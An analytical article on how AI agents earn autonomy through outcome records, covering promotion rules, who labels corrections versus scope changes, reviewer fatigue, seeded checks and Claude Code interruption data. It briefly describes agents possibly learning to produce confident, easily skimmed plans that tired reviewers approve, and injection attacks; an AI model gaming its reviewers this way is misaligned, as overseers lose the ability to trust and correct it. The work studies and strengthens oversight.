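# Who labels the outcomes that decide how much autonomy an AI earns

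## How a record of outcomes comes to decide an AI's autonomy

An AI agent is software, built on one or more AI models, that takes actions instead of only producing text. Agents edit code, answer customers, update databases and move money. Companies that deploy them have to decide how much an agent may do before a person checks its work, and many now base that decision on the agent's track record. The agent starts under close supervision, someone keeps a log of how its work turned out, and when the log looks good enough, the agent is allowed to do more on its own. Some regulators use the same approach.

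A labeller (a person, an organisation or another model) marks each entry in such an outcome log as a success, an error or neither. The agent's next promotion depends on the tally of these labels, so choosing one is also a small decision about the agent's autonomy, though the labeller may not think of it that way.

### What autonomy means for an agent

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea machines remotely. The SAE levels for self-driving cars are probably the best known today. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang set out a scale for AI agents that several later frameworks have adopted. They define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without its user, and they sort agents by the role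 left to the user. Their running example is a single agent, with the same model and tools throughout, that is asked for a research report on generative AI in the United States.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What remains for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages on request | Plans and drives the whole job |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share of the tasks | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks, can take over the agent's at any time |
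| L3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, asking for advice on sources and direction | Comments and requests changes, but cannot take over |
| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle, such as a login screen, or a step that needs sign-off | Supplies passwords, approves or rejects |
| L5 | Observer | Turns the original request into a finished report | Reads the activity log and can press an emergency off-switch |

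Autonomy in this sense differs from both an agent's capability and the range of things it can act on. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and an agent whose only tool is a calculator may work all day without supervision. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), also distinguishes an agent's "action-space" from its autonomy. A company can therefore promote an agent by giving it more tools or by requiring fewer approvals, and most schemes do both.

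One product can span several levels. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed 30 widely used agents on the scale. It rated HubSpot's agent builder, for example, at L1 to L3 while a customer is designing an agent and at L5 once an event such as a database change triggers that agent. These levels are also labels, which the researchers assigned from public documents and demos without testing how the agents behaved.

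Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose that a third party issue autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may operate in a particular environment. The developer submits a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. The third party then runs its own private tests and either issues the certificate or asks for a revised submission. They mention the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as possible issuers. The developer has to renew the certificate when the agent gets a new tool or environment, because either can change how the agent deals with its user.

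One proposed way to measure an agent's level of autonomy is an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if it reaches a chosen success threshold, it counts as L5. If it falls short, a standby user helps, at first only by approving and rejecting, then with advice, then with more help until the agent reaches the threshold. The user logs this help, and the log determines the level. The user may be a person who keeps a diary or another AI agent with automatic logging.

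A certificate of this kind sets an upper limit on an agent's autonomy and describes how much the agent relies on its user. It doesn't cover how well the agent's work has turned out at the firm that deployed it, and the evaluation behind it assumes that someone has already decided what counts as a completed task. The firm still has to choose how much autonomy to allow within that limit. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy as the level of accountability that an organisation is willing to assume for it, which seems right. Organisations increasingly base that willingness on a record of how the agent's past work turned out.

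### Autonomy that an agent earns

This arrangement is usually called earned autonomy. It centres on a promotion rule, a stated condition under which the system gets more freedom. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, gives an unusually complete example. Every new agent starts on probation in the lowest of four tiers, where it can read and list data but change nothing, however well it did in testing. Software then scores the agent from 0 to 100 on its latest fifty actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, efficiency 15%, and safety, consistency and compliance 20% each.

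The system promotes an agent only after its score has stayed above the threshold for the entire window. It demotes the agent immediately if the safety score drops below a fixed floor or if it detects an injection attack, in which planted text carries instructions meant to hijack the agent. An agent needs five more points to enter a tier than to stay in it, which keeps an agent near a boundary from moving repeatedly between tiers. In the top tier, which begins at 91, the agent has full access and people audit its work only afterwards.

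Other schemes use different evidence. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, grants an agent a level of autonomy for one class of task when its scorecard on a reference set of tests meets the requirement, and withdraws that level if, for example, a model upgrade makes the results worse. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, starts agents as "Interns" that may only observe. According to its *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, an agent moves up by passing five gates (performance, security validation, business value, incident record and governance sign-off), and any significant incident automatically demotes it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), an agent keeps its access rights only while it maintains the required trust metrics.

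Even a good record earns an AI only limited autonomy. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) attaches trust to single skills, so a sales agent may assess new leads alone but only draft contract terms for a person to use. Some actions, such as refunds above a threshold, require a human whatever the record. Some agents also get autonomy before they have a record. IMDA describes the automation company Dayos, which scored each type of IT request before its agent went live on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Dayos let the agent handle password resets and similar requests, about 60% of the total, on its own. The record came later, from an audit of a sample every two weeks.

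*The Agentic Company OS* leaves open exactly how outcomes should move a skill from one level to the next. This is the hard part, because someone has to label each outcome.

### Four jobs and one refund

Promoting an agent involves four jobs: doing the work, recording it, labelling it, and deciding whether to promote the agent. An invented case shows how these jobs can be separated.

An online shop lets an agent pay refunds of up to $50 without approval. The shop's promotion rule raises the limit to $200 once the agent has handled 200 refunds with no more than 2% corrected. The agent has handled 199, and the log shows four corrections. A customer then writes that a lamp has arrived with a scratched base, and the agent refunds $20. The next morning an employee opens the case and raises the refund to $35.

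Once the agent has done the work, the shop's payment system records it. The system stores both amounts, the time and the employee's account, but has no field for the reason. A poorer system might keep only the final amount, so the agent would appear to have paid $35 and nobody would see anything to question. If the agent writes its own summary of the case, it supplies the evidence for its own assessment. Guidance on record-keeping mostly concerns tampering. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, ask for traceable tool use and tamper-evident logs, and IMDA wants companies to make sure that nobody can delete the runs that went badly. Neither measure recovers a reason that nobody wrote down. Some products also give customers little information about usage. Staufer and colleagues found no usage monitoring for 12 of the 30 agents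 in their index, or only a notice when the user reached a rate limit.

The label depends on why the employee changed the amount. If the shop's policy sets $35 for scratches and the agent misread it, the change is a correction, which is a human change made because the system didn't do what it was asked. If the policy sets $20 and the employee added $15 because this was the customer's third bad delivery, it is a scope change, which means the person now wants something different from what was asked. The payment system shows the same two numbers in both cases. If the policy promises only "a partial refund", with no figure, the labeller has to decide afterwards what the agent's instructions had been.

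The employee might choose the label from a menu while closing the case, or a quality team might choose it a week later. The label could also come from the vendor that sold the agent, or from a model judge, a language model that grades or classifies another model's work. IMDA reports that the company Cyber Sierra uses a model judge with an agent that fills in security questionnaires. The judge checks whether each answer addresses the question, agrees with the retrieved evidence and contains no invented claims. In the shop, a model judge would read the refund policy and the customer's messages and return "correction" or "scope change". It could not take the third bad delivery into account unless someone had put that in the file. Somebody also has to write the judge's instructions, and a vendor that supplies both the agent and its judge holds two of the four jobs.

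The agent's promotion now depends on which label is chosen from the menu for the scratched lamp. If the label is "correction", the log has five corrections in 200 refunds, or 2.5%, and the agent's limit stays at $50. If it is "scope change", the log has four, or exactly 2%, and the agent may pay out up to $200 without anyone watching.

Designers of these schemes have thought hardest about who makes the final decision to promote an agent. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes promoting an agent when people need to correct a small and falling share of its outputs, but a human must authorise the promotion on record, and the agent cannot promote itself. In *The Agentic Company OS*, AI agents cannot write to the fields that store an agent's trust level. AWS lets one framework record the action, score it and change the tier, although the company that uses the framework can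 set the weights and thresholds. Keeping the agent out of the promotion decision gives little protection if the agent or its vendor supplies the labels used to make that decision.

One person or firm can hold all four jobs, or four can share them, and the phrase "a human in the loop" doesn't distinguish between these cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) similarly objects that discussions of human oversight in security work tend to treat the human as a single role, although there are several, with different authority and skills. In a small shop, the employee who raised the refund may also label it and set the agent's limit. Under the certificate proposal, the jobs are more separate. The developer supplies the agent and the argument for it, a standby user keeps the log of an assisted evaluation, and an outside body decides.

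### Two ways to get a label wrong

A missed failure is a task that the system got wrong but that is recorded as a success or a scope change. In the shop, this happens when the agent misreads the policy and the employee, in a hurry, chooses "customer goodwill" from the menu. The wrong label makes the vendor's product look better, and the vendor also earns more if it charges per successful case. The manager who promised savings gets the higher limit sooner, and the employee avoids spending time on an error report. The mistake harms customers, and later the shop too, once an agent that misreads policy can spend $200 at a time.

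The opposite mistake is to blame the agent for a failure it didn't cause. For example, an employee who wanted to be generous might log an error even though the agent followed the refund policy. This benefits whoever wrote a vague policy, because it shifts the blame to the software. It also benefits employees whose job is approving refunds, and a customer of the vendor who wants to dispute the bill. The agent then stays under supervision it no longer needs, and people who approve a long run of correct refunds may stop reading them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang list this kind of rubber-stamping among the unsolved problems of the approver role.

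In the framework that AWS describes, the rate at which human operators reject an agent's proposed actions caps its safety score, so a 30% rejection rate caps the score at 70. Every rejection counts, whatever the reason. An agent with fifteen rejections in fifty actions and perfect marks on everything else would have a total score of 94, below the 96 needed to enter the top tier. If the operator had rejected ten of those actions only because they changed their mind, and someone no longer counted them as rejections, the cap would rise to 90 and the total to 98, enough for promotion if it held for the whole window.

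The two mistakes can also cancel out. If five failures are missed and five others are wrongly attributed to the agent, the shop's correction rate is still correct, but ten entries are false and will mislead anyone who reads the log to learn where the agent goes wrong.

People probably discover failures wrongly attributed to the agent more often than failures that reviewers missed. The vendor or the team that runs the agent will want a wrongly attributed failure removed from the record. A missed failure looks like any other success, and nobody has a reason to reopen it unless the customer complains. A log that people revise only after disputes will therefore tend to overstate the agent's performance. IMDA similarly warns that when people rarely reject or modify an agent's actions, the agent may be doing well or the reviewers may be approving everything without checking it properly. Planted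 cases can help to tell which. AWS tests the agent by adding artificial requests with known right answers to live traffic. Testing the labeller requires a seeded check, in which someone plants a known error in the finished work and sees whether the reviewer notices it.

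## The Digital Apprentice: promotion by correction rate

Weber and Taneja describe a Digital Apprentice, an agent that learns to work the way one particular professional does and gains autonomy separately for each skill. They argue that existing scales of autonomy describe the levels but not what should move an agent from one level to the next. Their promotion rule, which they state precisely enough to check with arithmetic, is based mainly on the correction rate, the share of the agent's outputs that a person had to correct.

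### The tiers and the promotion rule

| Tier | What the agent does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0, observe-only | Watches people work and forms hypotheses, but produces nothing | Guides the dialogue |
| L0, sandbox | Writes drafts that stay isolated | Reviews every draft before it takes effect |
| L1, draft | Produces outputs intended for use | Approves each one before it has any outside effect |
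| L2, autonomous | Does the work alone under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

An L2 agent in The Digital Apprentice works much like an L5 agent in the numbering of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, whose L2 agents still share the work with a user.

To leave the observe-only stage, the agent needs only a human's authorisation after a set number of sessions. For every later promotion, the system divides the agent's outputs for that skill into consecutive windows of equal size. Weber and Taneja write c(x) = 1 if output x required a human correction and c(x) = 0 if it didn't. The correction rate of a window W is then

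ρ(W) = (sum of c(x) over the outputs in W) ÷ (number of outputs in W)

Condition C1 requires the current window's correction rate to be lower than the rate three windows earlier, and C2 requires it to be at or below a fixed threshold. If the organisation also has a validated automatic scorer, condition Q1 requires a set proportion of the window's outputs to reach an acceptable score. Even when the agent meets these conditions, it is not promoted until a human authorises the promotion on record.

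The system demotes a skill without a human decision when the skill's correction rate rises above a separate limit, or when incoming requests look too unlike those the agent has learned from. To return to the higher level, the agent has to meet the conditions again and get a new authorisation. Weber and Taneja let each organisation choose the window size, the correction threshold and the demotion limit.

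The formula takes c(x) as given, so someone must already have decided whether the output "required" a correction, and c(x) has no value for a scope change. Weber and Taneja recognise the problem elsewhere in their design. When quality scores fall, their system tries to tell whether the agent got worse, the professional's method changed or the scoring criteria shifted, and it responds differently to each. Making the same distinction would improve the correction rate.

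A wrong label can also affect what the agent learns. The system stores each human correction as a preference for the corrected version over the original, and uses these preferences to steer later outputs and perhaps to retrain the model. A human decision gets a weight of 1.0, while a comparison made by software alone got 0.35 in the pilot. If the professional changed a draft only because the client now wanted something else, the agent still learns that its original draft was wrong.

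The pilot tested other parts of the system. It used 40 to 60 prompts per arm. One model (Qwen) wrote the answers, and another (Gemma) graded them from 0 to 1 on six qualities, such as actionability and faithfulness to the professional's method. In the first arm, the average score was 0.717 when the agent could only look up the professional's material, and 0.957 after the system turned that material into structured guidance. In the second arm, requests on a new topic brought the average down to 0.930 and actionability to 0.770. Merging several differently written drafts raised these scores to 0.957 and 0.905.

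The model judge graded all these answers before any human had approved or corrected them, and Weber and Taneja report no confidence intervals or significance tests. They calculated no correction rates and promoted no agent. The pilot suggests that their system can raise the grade a model judge gives an answer, though the judge may be wrong. It gives no evidence about whether the promotion rule identifies agents that deserve more autonomy.

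### What fifty outputs can show

Suppose an organisation chooses windows of 50 outputs and a threshold of 5%. An agent drafts replies to clients, and its reviewer changed 4 of the latest 50 drafts. The correction rate is 8%, so the agent fails C2. A manager then reviews the four changes and decides that in two cases the client had asked for something new. The manager relabels those two as scope changes, the rate falls to 4%, and the agent passes. If the rate three windows earlier was 10%, the agent meets C1 either way, so whether it qualifies depends only on those two labels. The person who authorises the promotion should probably see the number of changed labels as well as the final rate.

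Fifty outputs are also a small sample, even when every label is right. If the agent's true error rate is p, the chance of 50 correct outputs in a row is (1 − p)^50, which falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. So if the reviewer finds nothing to correct in the whole window, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, which is above the threshold.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses this bound to work out how much checking an organisation must do before it can safely stop. To show that the error rate is below q, it needs about 3/q checked outputs without an error, which is 59 for a 5% error rate and 299 for 1%. The promotion rule is more lenient because it accepts two corrections in 50, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. An agent that gets 8% of its work wrong would meet C2 by luck in about 23% of windows, and it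 gets another chance with every new window.

C1 has a different problem. It requires the current rate to be lower than the rate three windows earlier, so the system can't apply it until it has four windows, or 200 outputs. If all 200 were correct, the true error rate is very probably below 1.5%, which is the strongest evidence these outputs could provide. But both rates would be zero, so C1, read strictly, would block the agent for as long as its record stayed perfect. An agent with a constant error rate of 2% would meet C1 in only about a third of windows, when chance made the later window look better. Weber and Taneja surely didn't intend this. An organisation could fix it by dropping C1 whenever both rates are already under the threshold.

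### When few corrections mean little checking

A more serious weakness is that a low correction rate may only mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this problem, which IMDA also warns about. They want organisations to monitor reviewers' engagement and recommend periodic seeded checks, but none of the promotion conditions includes a measure of the reviewer.

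A simple model shows how much this omission can matter. Assume that the reviewer never corrects a good output. An output then gets the label "correction" only if it is wrong and the reviewer notices. The probability of both is the probability that the output is wrong, multiplied by the probability that the reviewer notices when it is. So

observed correction rate = true error rate × detection rate

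A seeded check can estimate the detection rate. Suppose the organisation plants 40 known errors in the drafts and the reviewer catches 24, or 60%. The agent with an observed correction rate of 4% then has an estimated true error rate of 4% ÷ 0.6, or about 6.7%, and should fail a 5% threshold. With this reviewer, the observed rate would have to be 3% or less for the estimated true rate to be 5% or less. The run of error-free outputs needed to show a true rate below 5% would rise from 59 to 99.

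A detection rate of 60% may be optimistic. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic points out. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

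Anthropic also ran a seeded check on 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had none of their own projects at risk in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these prompts with an automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a clearly dangerous command should be easier to notice than a subtle mistake in a draft.

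If a reviewer's detection rate declined in a similar way, from 17% to 5%, the observed correction rate would fall by about 70% even though the agent had not changed. The agent would comfortably meet C1, because C1 treats a drop caused by a tiring reviewer the same as one caused by an improving agent.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a pattern of this kind in public software projects. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews that requested changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left 22% fewer comments on the code. Over the same months, approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient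 across the board. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and could not rule out that the agents had improved. If a promotion rule counted change requests as corrections, the correction rate would halve whether the agents had improved or reviewers had become more lenient towards them.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) expect the problem to last longer than temporary fatigue. Drawing on decades of research into automation, they argue that people who supervise a system for long enough lose the skills they need to catch its mistakes, because they no longer do the work themselves. They regard a falling rate of disagreement with the agent as a possible warning that reviewers have begun to give in, whereas under C1 a falling correction rate counts towards promotion.

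They also describe a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which reviewers then approve even faster. They argue from other people's studies and don't test this loop. But it could arise in the Digital Apprentice, which gives an acceptance the same full weight as a correction, whether or not the reviewer read the draft.

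Reviewers may have sensible reasons to check less. In Lijo's mathematical model, a reviewer weighs the time spent checking against the time lost when an error escapes. In one example, it takes an average of five minutes to find an error and ten to fix it, while an escaped error loses ten hours. Checking is then not worthwhile if the agent errs less than about 0.85% of the time. Above that rate, the reviewer adjusts the amount of checking so that about 0.85% of outputs contain an error that escapes, however good the agent is. This reviewer therefore catches about 92% of the errors of an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, but only about 58% of the errors of one that is wrong 2% of the time. An organisation can't keep using an old detection rate after the agent has improved.

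Reviewers' beliefs about the agent also matter. Lijo ran a small experiment in which an AI reviewer checked nine figures in each AI-written brief. When Lijo told the reviewer that the writer erred ten times less often than it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment involved no human reviewers, but telling a person that an agent has just earned a promotion could plausibly have a similar effect.

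### Measuring the reviewer

Planting errors is a better way to test how well reviewers check than asking them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks participants could run but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they missed.

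The experiment also shows that the detection rate depends heavily on which errors someone plants. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. An observed correction rate of 4% would mean a true error rate of about 5% at the first detection rate and 50% at the second. Planted errors therefore need to resemble the agent's actual mistakes in kind and difficulty. Participants' attention also seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after one and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though these numbers are small.

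Airports have used seeded checks for years. Software inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the security officer notices them. Many countries require this. At many airports under EU rules, officers who score too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied a European airport where officers caught 88% of the inserted items. They asked 51 officers to rate a sample of the images, and 34% of the images had a visible fault or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Officers who recognise a fake can score well without being good at finding real weapons, so the 88% may overstate how many real weapons they would catch.

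Planted items also change how people search. Searchers tend to miss things that rarely occur, and airports insert threats partly to make them less rare. An organisation that plants 40 errors among 400 drafts may therefore get more careful reviewing than before. But the measured detection rate applies to work with planted errors, and will probably fall if the organisation stops planting them.

The organisation has to remove planted errors before they do harm and exclude them from the correction rate, so that the agent isn't blamed for mistakes it didn't make. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, suggest that banks plant wrong but harmless proposals and intercept them before they run. They would also look at how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If the logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex,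 Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent one autonomy tier higher than its settings indicate, because in practice nobody is approving its actions.

Another decision is where in the process to plant the errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws across all of an AI company's agent activity and measuring the share that neither AI monitors nor people catch. Testing only the human reviewers would miss every error that the monitors failed to pass on to them. The Digital Apprentice has the same gap at L2, where the human sees only exceptions and most outputs get c(x) = 0 because nobody looked at them. The correction rate can therefore fall after promotion even if the agent has not improved, which makes a demotion limit based on that rate less sensitive when the agent has the most freedom. Weber and Taneja keep automatic checks running at L2, so catching errors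 there depends largely on the quality of those checks.

The simple formula also assumes that every correction marks a real error. Epidemiologists face the same problem with medical tests that sometimes give a positive result for healthy people. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain the usual remedy:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

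Here sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is the share of good outputs that the reviewer leaves alone. Suppose the reviewer with 60% detection also logs a correction on 2% of good drafts, perhaps because some of those corrections are really scope changes. The observed rate of 4% then implies a true error rate of about 3.4% instead of 6.7%, which puts the agent under the 5% threshold. When errors are rare, a few false alarms can matter as much as many missed errors. A seeded check should therefore also include outputs that someone has already confirmed correct.

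These estimates are often rough. Edwards and colleagues correct a survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive for HIV, and get an estimate of 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of that uncertainty comes from measuring the test's false positive rate on only 32 uninfected people. Forty planted errors is also a small sample. If the reviewer catches 24 of them, the real detection rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 74%. An observed error rate of 4% would then imply a true rate between about 5.4% and 9%, and the small number of outputs in the window adds further uncertainty.

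Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. But they warn that tracking reviewers in this way is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the results to judge their staff.

### Two other designs: planted tests and rewritten drafts

The trust score that AWS describes relies less on reviewers' corrections, and the system also tests the agent with artificial cases. To mark these, software checks whether the agent called the expected tools in the expected order and avoided forbidden ones. It doesn't grade the wording of the agent's answer, which can vary from run to run. This makes the result clear and hard to dispute. But an agent that looks up a purchase, opens the refund tool and pays the customer $20 instead of $35 would pass, because it called the right tools in the right order. The mistake would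 go undetected unless another measure caught the wrong amount.

The artificial cases also provide no information about the human operators, whose rejections limit the agent's safety score. An operator who approves everything without reading leaves that score uncapped, so inattention helps the agent, as it does in the Digital Apprentice. The designers could reduce this problem by occasionally showing operators a planted bad action and using the results to adjust the cap.

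In *Earned Autonomy*, the game developer Schachter describes a system that scores agents by what the user does with their drafts. Schachter built it to manage agents that sort support requests, file expenses and write to publishers. For each agent and type of task, the system keeps running totals of successes and failures, both starting at 1. The trust score is the number of successes divided by the sum of the two totals. If the user dismisses a draft, the system adds 2 to the failures. If the user approves it, the credit depends on how much of the text the user changed first.

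| Share of the draft changed before approval | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| None | 1 success |
| 1–15% | 0.7 of a success |
| 16–40% | 0.3 of a success |
| 41–70% | No effect |
| 71% or more | 0.5 of a failure |

Before adding this measure, Schachter found that agents were earning full autonomy for drafts that the user had quietly rewritten. The measure also removes some of the labeller's discretion, because software calculates the change instead of a person choosing a category from a menu. Schachter calls it the most useful single feature of the system, but the article includes no data on how well the scores match the quality of the work.

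The system measures how much the user changed, which can be a poor guide to how important the change was. If a user corrects an invoice from $1,000 to $10,000, the edit adds only a zero, so the agent still gets at least 0.7 of a success. If a user rewrites a good email because the plan has changed, the agent gets half a failure, because the system can't tell a correction from a change of scope.

It also gives full credit for a draft that the user approved without reading. An agent qualifies for the highest level of autonomy when its trust score is at least 0.85 and its uncertainty, which is 2 divided by the sum of the two totals, is no more than 0.15. Twelve unedited approvals are enough, although a separate check on the stakes can still hold back a particular action. Those approvals are compatible with a true error rate of up to 22% even if the user read every draft carefully, and they are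 almost no evidence of reliability if the user didn't read the drafts.

Schachter's system does handle old evidence better. Once a type of task has gone a week without an update, the system multiplies its totals for successes and failures by 0.95 every day, though neither can fall below 1. An agent with 48 successes and 2 failures would lose the highest level of autonomy after about five weeks without new evidence. Because both totals shrink together, its trust score hardly changes, but the uncertainty grows. The system also raises the uncertainty automatically when the underlying AI model changes, since the agent earned its record with a different model.

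Schachter credits the decay with catching a drop in the quality of one agent's emails after a provider updated its model. Within two weeks, the agent was back to writing drafts for approval. But the decay by itself would have demoted a flawless agent on the same schedule. It helps because it brings the human back to review the agent's work, and because new rewrites and dismissals count for more against a smaller record. AWS's window covers the last fifty actions, however old, so an agent that was busy in spring and idle all summer would start the autumn with its spring score.

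## Interruptions in Claude Code: correction or change of requirements

A correction rate is only useful if someone has separated corrections from changes of mind. When a user stops Claude Code in the middle of its work and types something new, the log records the interruption but not whether the agent had done anything wrong. Anthropic tried to draw a similar distinction in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The paper also used records of how people supervise Claude Code to argue that Anthropic's models could handle more freedom than people give them.

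### Anthropic's argument for more latitude

The study uses data from Anthropic's public API and from Claude Code. The API, which other companies' software uses to access Claude, supplied 998,481 individual actions from thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not link them into sessions. Claude Code supplied whole sessions, but for only one product. Anthropic counted interruptions per turn. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question, or is stopped by the user.

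New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%. Experienced users also gave Claude more freedom in advance. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%.

Anthropic says people change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user approves each action beforehand and so rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that Claude Code's default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to keep using it. Whatever the cause, a promotion rule that counted interruptions would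 make the same agent look almost twice as bad with experienced users as with new ones.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Among the public, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. It grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and ambitions were changing as well as the models' abilities.

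Anthropic combined these findings with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. It concluded that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It also advised policymakers against requiring a human to approve every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

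The comparison with METR's estimate is weak evidence for an overhang. METR measures how long a task would take a person, while Anthropic measured how long Claude runs before it stops, and Anthropic says the two are not directly comparable. The fall in staff interventions is more relevant, but interventions would also fall if staff paid less attention, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

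Anthropic takes a rising interruption rate among the public as a sign of attentive oversight, and a falling intervention rate among its staff as a sign of better results. Both interpretations may be right, since Anthropic had other evidence alongside each rate. But Anthropic counted both the rise and the fall in favour of more autonomy, so we can't judge from the rate whether an agent has earned it unless we also know why people stepped in.

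### Why people stopped the agent

Anthropic published the five reasons for interruptions listed below. The last column shows how many interruptions of each kind there would be in 100 turns if users interrupted 9% of them.

| Reason for the interruption | Share of interruptions | Per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | 2.9 |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | 1.5 |
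| The user had received enough help to continue alone | 7% | 0.6 |
| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing, themselves | 7% | 0.6 |
| To change requirements mid-task | 5% | 0.5 |
| Not listed | 32% | 2.9 |

The last column is only an illustration, because the 9% describes experienced users, while the reasons come from interruptions in interactive Claude Code sessions generally. Still, it shows how much the failure rate depends on which interruptions count as failures. If they all count, the agent fails 9 times in 100 turns. If only missing context and corrections count, it fails about 2.9 times, and a company that allowed 3 failures per 100 turns would promote it. If slow or excessive work also counts, the number rises to 4.4, and the company would not promote it.

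The largest listed category is the least helpful because it combines the agent's errors with the user's omissions. A user who interrupts to say that the tests need a particular database may be pointing to an instruction the agent ignored, or supplying a fact that nobody had written down. If half of these interruptions only supplied missing context, the agent's failures would fall to about 1.4 per 100 turns. Anthropic's figures don't show the actual split, and another 32% of interruptions were for unlisted reasons.

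Claude assigned these labels. It analysed each interruption with the surrounding session and grouped similar reasons, and staff then merged some closely related groups and edited their names. Staff couldn't read the underlying sessions because of privacy rules, but they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. In a check on API data, Claude was nearly always right when it decided that no human was involved in an action, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Telling an agent's error from a user's omission is harder than detecting whether a human was involved.

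*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. In another 45.7% of turns, they waited until the agent had stopped, then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Interruptions therefore made up only about one in eleven of their objections. These developers are early adopters who may be unusually demanding, and not every objection means the agent was wrong. Even so, 9 failures per 100 turns, which looked like the harshest count, may be much too low.

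Real changes of mind seem to be fairly rare in coding. Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions by user behavior and found "mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of the others. This fits reasonably well with Anthropic's 5% for changed requirements, though Anthropic's figure is a share of interruptions, not sessions. In a survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers also reported that they mostly step in when an agent departs from the intent, scope or direction of the task. If half of all human changes in a company's log are labeled as new requirements, someone should probably check those labels.

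### Was the requirement there when the agent acted?

The labeller can settle many ambiguous entries by checking whether the requirement was stated, or could reasonably have been inferred, when the agent acted. If so, and the agent didn't meet it, the human's change is a correction. If the requirement appeared only later, the change is a scope change.

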